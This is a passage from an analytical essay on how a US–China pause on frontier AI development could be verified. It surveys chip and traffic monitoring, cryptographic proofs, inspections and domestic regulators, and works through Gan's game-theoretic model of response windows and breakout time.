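Re-running work to check the accounts also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak model weights or code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

They consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes. A group of 128 chips serving users sends out only text, perhaps 100,000 word fragments a second at four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. If the connection were limited to that rate, one exchange would take 58 days, and training takes many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors could enforce such a limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code, though they would have to watch for hidden cables. A cheater would try to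 compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and research on distributed training is making both easier.

Reinforcement learning is a further problem because a model learns from huge numbers of its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts looks much like serving users. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the earlier phase, pre-training, and accept that agreements may later have to cover the rest of training.

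They also assess several ways of monitoring the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording everything that passes through the cable between a cluster and the outside world.

| Method | What the checker learns | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring power use | Whether the pattern looks like training | A state can probably disguise the pattern | Measurable today, but unreliable against a state |
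| Secure zone inside the chip | Whether approved code is running | Existing chips may not withstand a state's attacks | Available on some recent chips |
| Guard processor beside the chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared job | Someone may defeat the tamper-proof casing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Recording a cluster's traffic | Raw evidence of what the cluster did | Leaves out undeclared clusters | Research stage |

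Cryptographic proofs would require less trust in anyone's equipment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool for proving that a particular model gave a particular reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 word fragments was about 19 megabytes, and a checker could confirm it in about 17 seconds. But the system used about 72 times the computing needed to serve the model alone, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

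If a checker demanded proofs for one reply in 1,000, chosen at random afterwards, the overhead would fall to about 7 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that such proofs could "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". But a proof that some chips served an approved model does not show what the other chips were doing, so the accounts would still be necessary.

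*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, found that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. A pause that started sooner would have to rely on cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is a survey by a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily. It concludes that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart.

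This seems right, and it makes an early pause much more expensive. A data centre that has been shut down is easy to check because it uses hardly any power, but its owner loses the income from existing models. Governments could reduce the loss by switching off only as many chips as a forbidden training run would need, if they trusted the count of chips.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All of this concerns declared chips. Methods for finding undeclared chips differ in how much cooperation they need. The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for the hardware.

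Satellites and data on electricity use can be used without the other side's permission, but they work best for large sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts and needs a lot of cooling. One with 1,000 draws between one and two megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial building. A cheater would therefore prefer several small sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Inspectors may then have to monitor quite small data centres, which would cost more and create more places where they could accidentally see something secret.

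A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that a country has a hidden site but can't rule one out, which is why informants and intercepted messages probably matter as much as satellites. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheater could gain before the other side responds.

### Promising not to do certain research

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a training run just below a fixed limit on computation would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. A lasting pause may therefore also have to restrict research, which is much harder to observe.

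*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms but does not settle which research a treaty should ban. The paper cites an earlier finding that about half of the innovations used in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

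Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually want to try its methods on more chips. The largest clusters would be monitored, and inspectors could review the code of training runs there for unfamiliar methods. This would not stop a project that has enough chips of its own, but it would keep secret discoveries out of the biggest data centres.

Researchers could also expose a secret project. Perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and any of them might talk. A treaty could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical sites. That treaty gives each member the right to demand a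 short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever used it. Members of an AI treaty might also find such a right too provocative to use.

Known laboratories are easier to check. Full-time auditors could work inside them, much as American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see the laboratory's trade secrets. But someone would have to make sure that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

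Scher estimates that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering could begin quickly, while most chip monitoring needs more development. These tools, particularly software that monitors researchers' computers, could also be used for political repression.

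Automating AI research could undermine much of this verification. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. A government that wants a ban on research therefore has reason to seek one before its rival has such systems.

Plan A relies more on openness. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run. The plan's default version would also make most of the laboratories' algorithmic secrets public. Inspectors would then have less to protect, and a model much better than its published methods could explain would look suspicious. But the leader would give away much of its lead, and a hidden project could use everyone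 else's discoveries. Full transparency probably suits only governments that already care more about stopping than about staying ahead.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a milder version, in which companies would go back to sharing information on computing power, data and model architecture. It argues that American and Chinese developers mostly understand the industry-wide figures already, so publishing them should hardly change the balance between the two countries. Such figures would help negotiators choose a sensible limit but would not show that anyone had kept to it.

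### What an inspection gives away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, recounts that the talks on a full ban failed and that the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

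In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this kind of problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side needs enough access to see whether the other complies, but that access may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a crisis or war. In simplified form, let *a* be the least access that reassures the checking side, and *s* the most that the inspected side can safely allow. A deal is possible only if *a* is no larger than *s* in both directions. In 1963, *a* was seven inspections a year for Washington and *s* was three for Moscow, although both numbers were political judgments, not technical ones.

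The gap depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

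Designers can try to raise *s* by letting the checker learn only whether the other side has complied. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The article objects that AI gives off no comparable signal. Nobody can tell from a model's files whether it will disobey an order. This objection is strong against promises about how models behave, but weaker against a limit on computation, since chips and electricity are physical.

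Lawfare describes a digital counterpart, in which one party runs an agreed program on its secret data and shows the other only the result and evidence that it used the right program and data. There is also interest in such methods outside the West. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University published an essay in August 2026 titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

War on the Rocks adds a requirement of "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Even then, a long series of harmless answers may together be revealing. For example, regular reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected side also has to worry about what better AI will extract from the stored data in ten years. War on the Rocks concedes that the idea that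 filtering can work against a state is still conjecture.

The alternative is to lower *a* by promising less. The article's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, without capping anything. Such an agreement gives warning and is easier to accept, but it doesn't pause development.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that good preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. This preparation would mean developing affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

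*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the most direct attempt to find common ground. Its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and others. They draw lessons from past cooperation, including its limits, and ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They then discuss three approaches that they regard as complementary, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Resident auditors would presumably count as oversight, FlashProve as proof, and limits on chip connections as infrastructure.

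Shih and colleagues find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that arrangements both countries could accept need more research and testing and the involvement of authorities and companies. They do not claim that a complete system is ready. They also consider how to develop tools that both sides trust, because either government would suspect a device that only its rival had built. The paper commits neither government, but it shows, as few earlier proposals for an AI pause did, that specialists from both countries can describe the problem in the same terms.

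### Could domestic regulators certify compliance?

Each government could instead certify its own companies, which would expose the fewest secrets. Neither country has a regulator that could do this convincingly today.

Chinese regulators have broader powers over companies. They can inspect training data and algorithms, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express article by China technology analyst Poe Zhao. But those rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, so they might not cover a model trained only for internal use. A newer Chinese framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. No outside evaluator has a right to stay in a Chinese laboratory during training.

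Responsibility is also spread across many Chinese agencies, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, some agencies lack technical skills, and many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

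The United States has plenty of expertise but weaker powers. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. IAPS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and would be an obvious choice for tracking chips, has a fairly small budget and outdated technology.

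California has gone further than the US federal government. Its frontier AI law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims, as Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. But the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept a certificate from one US state as a national promise.

A well-funded regulator might catch a company that secretly broke the limit, and its government would have good reason to want that. But if the government itself ordered the secret run, the regulator would certify whatever it was told to. American sceptics expect this of China. NIPP, a US security think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement. China could equally doubt an American agency that answers to a president who has promised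 never to stifle AI.

A more credible arrangement would have domestic regulators do the daily work while foreign or joint inspectors re-checked a random sample of sites. Regulators would have to keep accurate records because they could not predict which ones the other side would check, and foreigners would enter far fewer buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it combines records of declared nuclear material with its own inspections, cameras and satellite images. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-Chinese dialogue to prepare verification measures. Trying joint checks on a few civilian data centres would be a modest start.

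## How much time each side has to answer a secret violation

Finding a secret training run is useful only if the side that finds it can still respond. If American intelligence learned in March that China had resumed training in January, the United States could restart its own programme and keep most of its lead. If it learned two years later, China might already be ahead. The response window is the period after a violation begins when the other side can still respond in time to keep its position.

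Answering a secret violation takes time because someone has to find evidence, officials have to decide whether the violation matters, and the laboratories have to start training again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the time available to respond and whether two rival governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating within it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the two countries the leader and the follower, and the obvious candidates are the United States and China.

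### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when both sides stop, and the follower secretly carries on. The follower will probably need more than six months to catch up, because part of its earlier progress came from learning what the leader had already worked out, and there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

In the simple version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, *a*. Diffusion, the flow of methods and know-how from the leader, also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the gap is G when the leader stops, then u = δG/a is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from own research at that moment. The follower's catch-up time, in months, is

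T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, add a/δ to the gap. The sum shrinks at the constant rate δ, like a radioactive substance. It starts at G + a/δ, and the follower has caught up when only a/δ is left. The first amount is 1 + u times the second, and a decline by that factor takes ln(1 + u)/δ months.

Suppose the gap is 100 points. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind was advancing 100 points every six months, or about 16.7 a month. Catching up in 12 months then requires u to be about 3.92, which makes δ = ln(4.92)/12, or about 0.133. At first, diffusion supplies 13.3 of the 16.7 points a month, and the follower's own research supplies the other 3.4.

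| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap (points) | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower covers half the distance in less than four months, but needs about three months for the last 12 points.

Gan chose the model's parameters to produce a catch-up time of 12 months, so the model is not evidence for that figure. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote Plan A. The group judged that the American lead was about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The model shows how much diffusion those two judgments imply. Diffusion has to account for 94 per cent of the follower's progress with a four-month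 lead, about 80 per cent with a six-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. Anyone who thinks Chinese laboratories rely much less on American work should therefore expect a shorter catch-up time.

Gan's main results use a fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve and computing power grows. This version also starts with a 12-month catch-up time, and its δ is 0.106. That value should not be used in the simple formula, where it gives about 16 months.

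In the simple version, suppose the leader slows to half speed, or 8.3 points a month, instead of stopping. The gap shrinks to about 37 points, where the follower is moving at the same speed. The follower never overtakes, but if the leader then had to stop, it would stay ahead for only about 6.8 months. Pacing alone for a long time can therefore greatly shorten the pause the leader could take later, even while it is still visibly ahead.

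### The temptation to cheat and the price of monitoring

A government considering a secret run has to weigh what it could gain against the chance that its rival finds out in time. In Gan's model, avoiding catastrophe is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the outcome is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

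| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| This country breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| This country waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 by pausing.

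Monitoring changes the value of cheating. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if there were a violation, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). In that case the cheater gets 3.2. If they do find something, the other country restarts, since racing at 1.0 beats waiting at 0.6, and the cheater also gets only 1.0. (Whether a government would really carry out this threat is a separate problem.)

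Complying has to be worth at least as much as this gamble:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−mw), so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi), the temptation to break out. Deterrence therefore requires monitoring (m) of at least ξ/w, so halving the window (w) doubles the minimum.

Gan assumes that each unit of *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

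At the start of the pause, with a window of 12 months, deterrence needs 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. That costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is still better than racing. A shorter window needs more monitoring, until the cost uses up the whole gain. That happens when

w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the governments have less time than this critical window to respond to a secret violation, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them. They could still build the monitoring system, but in this model both would rather race than pay for it.

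With more time, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because both governments will still race if each expects the other to cheat. The cost of 27 does not include military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman considered a central obstacle to arms control. If a government counts those as a cost of monitoring, the critical window gets longer.

### Why the window shrinks during the pause

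Neither country's models improve during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but computing power keeps growing. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so after a year the same model can support research at twice the speed. A follower that breaks out in month 12 therefore has the same gap to close as one that breaks out on the first day, but closes it faster.

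The simple formula gives a fair idea of the effect. Doubling own research from 3.4 to 6.8 points a month cuts u from 3.92 to 1.96 and the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Another year of growth cuts it to 5.1. The fuller model gives slightly longer times:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
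| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, reviewers could find that both countries still do better by continuing the agreement. By month 24, deterring violations would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

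An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to be able to find a violation within ten months. If the follower violates the pause at the start, this leaves two months to respond. If it does so in month 12, the inspectors find out more than a month after it has caught up. Negotiators could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

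They could also limit the growth in computing power. In the model, the window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows, so if that capacity stayed fixed, the window would too. This matters for the longer pauses on frontier development that Plan A (five years, from 2035 to 2040) and the October group (ten years) propose. The group's plan to replace training chips with inference-only ones would probably do more to preserve the window than any realistic improvement in inspections, provided it also covered existing chips.

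Plan A draws nearly the opposite conclusion about computing power. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that new algorithms would spread to a secret project but additional chips would not. Plan A therefore deliberately lets computing power grow while heavily restricting algorithmic progress.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about which chips a cheater can use. Gan's follower secretly resumes its normal programme, with computing power that grows throughout the pause. In Plan A, inspectors watch the declared data centres, so a secret project can use only hidden chips. One median estimate of the hidden stock in that discussion was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for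 AI research. If governments had good records of new chips, the hidden stock should grow slowly, and the window for a secret breakout might hardly shrink.

But a country could also send the inspectors home and restart openly with everything it has. The other side would know at once but would still have to respond fast. The AI Futures Project itself calls unused computing power "dry tinder", because it could make AI progress very fast once an agreement collapsed. Good inspections give the other side more time to respond to secret cheating, but an open breakout still becomes more dangerous as the total number of chips grows.

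### What would move the deadline

Month 18.9 depends on all the assumed inputs. Gan changes several of them one at a time:

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | month 14.8 |
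| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | month 25.5 |

Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 the time left is only as long as a follower needs to catch up. A follower that broke out later could not draw level before the scheduled restart, so the payoffs no longer apply. This qualifies the result for halved costs, because the deterrence and participation limits have not yet met by then.

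If verification cost twice as much, an agreement would be impossible from the start, because the governments would need a window of almost 14 months and have only 12. Some of the verification methods described earlier are far from ready, and researchers do not know what they would cost a state that expects determined cheating. The true cost could easily be half or double the assumed figure.

Preparing to restart is probably the easiest way to gain time, since each month of delay in restarting shortens cooperation by roughly four months. But laboratories that can resume within days are also better prepared to break the agreement themselves, so these preparations might alarm a rival.

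Safety research affects the calculation without changing the catch-up time. Gan supposes that both countries commit to the same safety research and verify that they are doing it. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe associated with a compliant 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. A similar proportional cut lowers the 10 per cent in the payoff table to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating then looks slightly less attractive and monitoring is worth slightly more, which together extend cooperation by more than six months.

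The direction of this effect seems right. The size is much less certain, because Gan applies a percentage from one part of the model to an invented probability in another. Checking the safety programme would also add to the cost of monitoring, and the gain disappears if it adds more than 27 per cent.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with more computing power relies less on the leader and catches up faster. Gan keeps the lag at six months and lowers the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, increasing its own research to compensate. When that share falls from 81 to 41 per cent, the initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months, which is below the critical window, so the pause never starts.

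If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the assumed monitoring cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so an agreement could start after all. Better verification therefore matters most between close rivals.

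Two countries with equally capable models present a different problem. A cheater is ahead from the first day, so the time needed to draw level is zero. What matters is how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. If that takes Δ months of progress at the speed of the original race, the window in month *d* of the pause is

w = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12))

The 12s in the formula come from research capacity doubling every 12 months. If a lead must be worth 12 months to be decisive (Δ = 12), each side initially has 12 months to answer a secret violation, but only 7.0 months by month 12 and 3.9 by month 24, so cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a lead worth six months is decisive, no agreement is possible at the assumed monitoring cost.

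The same formula applies when the leader cheats. In the main example, Gan assumes China has 12 months to respond to an American breakout, however long the pause has lasted. But American computing power grows too. If 12 months of American progress at full speed would be decisive, China has less time to respond than the United States does, and cooperation again ends in month 12.4. A pause that reassures the United States about China could therefore fail because China has too little time to respond to an American breakout.

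Negotiators also have to decide whether the follower may catch up legally. Freezing each country at its current level preserves the gap. A common ceiling lets China build models up to the American level, which it might reach within the first year or so if catching up takes 12 months. The countries would then be equal, and with Δ = 12 the window would have shrunk to about seven months. China would probably accept a common ceiling more readily, but monitoring would be harder to finance after the first year. Unequal stakes can also change the date, because the country that gains less from cooperation is more tempted to cheat.

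### What a 32 per cent chance of detection leaves unprotected

At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has about a 32 per cent chance of being detected within the window. At the start of the pause, detection would take 31 months on average, far longer than the window. A 32 per cent chance is still enough to deter cheating because detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.5, while a successful breakout raises it by only 0.7.

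The monitoring makes cheating a worse choice than complying for a government with exactly these payoffs. But a government that cheats anyway succeeds about 68 per cent of the time, so the monitoring gives little protection against one that values control more, thinks it can hide a violation better than most, or fails to control its own armed forces.

Governments might therefore want a higher chance of detection than deterrence strictly requires, but in this model they would not pay for much more. The highest rate they would accept at the start, 0.0556 findings a month, gives only about a 49 per cent chance of detection over 12 months. A 90 per cent chance would require 0.192 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Monitoring would have to be about 70 per cent cheaper for that to be worthwhile.

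Plan A aims for much better protection. A reader commenting on the plan quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that, in its scenario, a secret project has less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader objects that China could gain from agreeing to the plan and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

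This objection holds only if a country loses little when its cheating fails. If the United States restarts development as soon as it finds the secret project, the race resumes and China loses the benefits of the pause. But if the United States hesitates for a year, China gains from having slowed American development. Without a quick response, the low probability of success would not be enough to deter cheating.

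### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast, and the date is sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. No evidence supports the value of 4 that each country places on control. If that value were 5, the gain from cooperating would rise to 1.65, but the temptation would also rise. The critical window would be about 8.1 months, and cooperation would end around month 14.

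The risks in the payoff table are also much lower than those in the scenario behind the model, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because at first a restart would be too dangerous to be a believable threat. If Gan lowers the scenario's risk so that a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth much less to each side, and cooperation ends almost immediately at the assumed monitoring cost. The same model can therefore support a pause of a year and a half or almost none, depending on how dangerous the governments think a race is.

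It is also unclear whether catching up with a paused leader would be decisive. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen models, but in the main simulation the leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level and date. The follower gains from a breakout only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack.

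Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could end the pause, and a government might refuse to reveal how it knew about a violation. The model treats each review date separately, but repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, since a cheater would also lose future agreements. Secret investment in chips could make cooperation harder.

This analysis comes from one preprint, which calibrates its model with invented numbers for illustration. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. Readers can check the formulas above by hand. The general result, that growing computing power can shorten the response window while the visible gap stays the same, depends much less on the invented numbers than the dates do.

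### Setting limits by breakout time

Governments could also decide how much response time they want and set the limit accordingly. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did roughly this by capping centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

A proposal from September 2026 applies the same rule to AI. It would cap permitted capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to develop something gravely dangerous, such as AI systems that improve themselves without human help or models that enable biological attacks. The margin is deliberately large because the estimate may be badly wrong. If an estimated breakout time of three years turned out to be one year, institutions would probably still have time to act, whereas an estimated one year might turn out to be four months.

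The main argument for a low ceiling is that AI progress speeds itself up. In Gan's scenario, developers racing at full speed take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three months to cover the second half. Stopping at the halfway point would therefore leave much less time than the remaining distance suggests. A limit based only on whether today's model is dangerous could permit a safe model that is only a few months from a dangerous one.

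A pause needs both enough breakout time and a long enough response window, in Gan's sense. Breakout time is how long it takes to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, while the follower's response window is how long it takes to get from its own level to the leader's. Suppose the United States is a year ahead, but both countries are close to the danger level. The follower may need many months to catch up, while the leader could reach a dangerous capability within weeks.

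Breakout time also shrinks as computing power grows. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, a breakout time of 24 months falls to about 16 months after one year of the pause and just under 10 after two. Keeping it at 24 months would require a limit on chips, a lower ceiling on models, or both. The September proposal lets one partly substitute for the other, so a pause could permit a stronger model if each developer held fewer chips. It would also let the authority in charge lower the ceiling if someone published a more efficient training method.

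Lowering the ceiling could mean destroying existing models. According to the proposal, self-improving AI may be only one or two years away at the current pace, which is too close for a two-year margin. The proposal would therefore require destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. The leader would lose a great deal, and a rival could not easily confirm that the models had been destroyed.

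Breakout time is also much harder to measure for AI than for uranium. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh enriched material, and physicists on both sides can do the same calculation. Nobody has a comparable formula for how far a model is from improving itself, and forecasts differ by years. As with agreed warning signs, each government would prefer the estimate that burdened it less. The rule still seems useful for choosing an initial limit with a generous margin, but if a treaty adjusted the limit automatically, the parties would need to agree beforehand on who makes the estimate and which evidence can change it.

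## Keeping a lever after stopping frontier development

Having time to respond helps a government only if it has some way to respond. A country that stops frontier development may therefore want to keep a lever. This is something it can still do, or withhold, to make its rival keep the bargain, and the obvious option is to resume development.

In Gan's game, inspections deter China from cheating on a pause only if China expects the United States to restart development after finding a violation. China gets a payoff of 2.5 if it complies. Suppose it instead starts a secret training run, and American inspectors find the run with months to spare. If the United States restarts, the race resumes and China gets 1.0. If the United States stays paused, China gets 3.2, the same as if nobody had found the run. So if China expects the United States to stay paused, it does better by cheating, even if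 inspectors would catch every violation on the first day.

### When a threat to restart is believable

After finding a violation, a government will restart only if it would rather race than wait. Gan writes the condition as

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The left side is the value a country regains by restarting. Control of the outcome (Z) is worth 4, a country that joins the race can expect half of that value (χ), and it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the race (1 − p₂), so the left side is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

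The right side is what the country loses by restarting. It loses 0.8 by developing (c) and 0.2 by waiting (d), a difference of 0.6. Racing also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent (p₁) to 40 per cent (p₂). The country values survival alone at 1 (Y), so the added risk is a further loss of 0.2. The total is 0.8, so the country is better off restarting and the threat is believable.

Racing beats waiting by a fairly thin margin. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above about 53 per cent and nothing else changed, waiting would be better. At the 80 per cent risk in the scenario behind the model, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0, even if a lone Chinese breakout is just as dangerous as a race. An American president who believed these numbers would protest but stay paused, and China could predict this.

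That is why cooperation at this level of risk cannot begin until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race easier to survive. This delay is a problem for supporters of a pause, because those who most want a pause tend to think a race would probably be catastrophic, and a government that agreed with them would struggle to convince anyone that it would start a race.

A government could try to bind itself to restarting, for example with a law that ends the pause automatically when inspectors report a violation, but the legislature could suspend that law in a crisis. Threatening a limited restart might be more believable. The United States could train models only up to the level the cheater had reached, which would be less dangerous than an all-out race. Gan's game doesn't include this option because its restarts are all or nothing.

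Alternatively, the United States could stay paused and use a lever that reduces the value of China's breakout. If inspectors had a 32 per cent chance of finding the breakout in time, the reduction would have to be at least 2.2 to make cheating unattractive. If they had a 90 per cent chance, 0.8 would be enough. So a mild penalty can work where monitoring is good, but where monitoring is weak the penalty has to remove most of what the cheater gained. The holder must also be willing to use the lever, so using it has to be better for the holder than tolerating the breakout.

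### When one side expects to win the race

So far both countries have expected equal shares of control if the race resumes. A leader with better models and more chips would probably expect more than half. Gan varies the leader's share and leaves everything else alone:

| Leader's share of control in a race | Follower's payoff from complying | Follower's payoff from racing | Window needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
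|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.68 | 1.12 | 5.39 | month 25.7 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 8.94 | month 10.8 |
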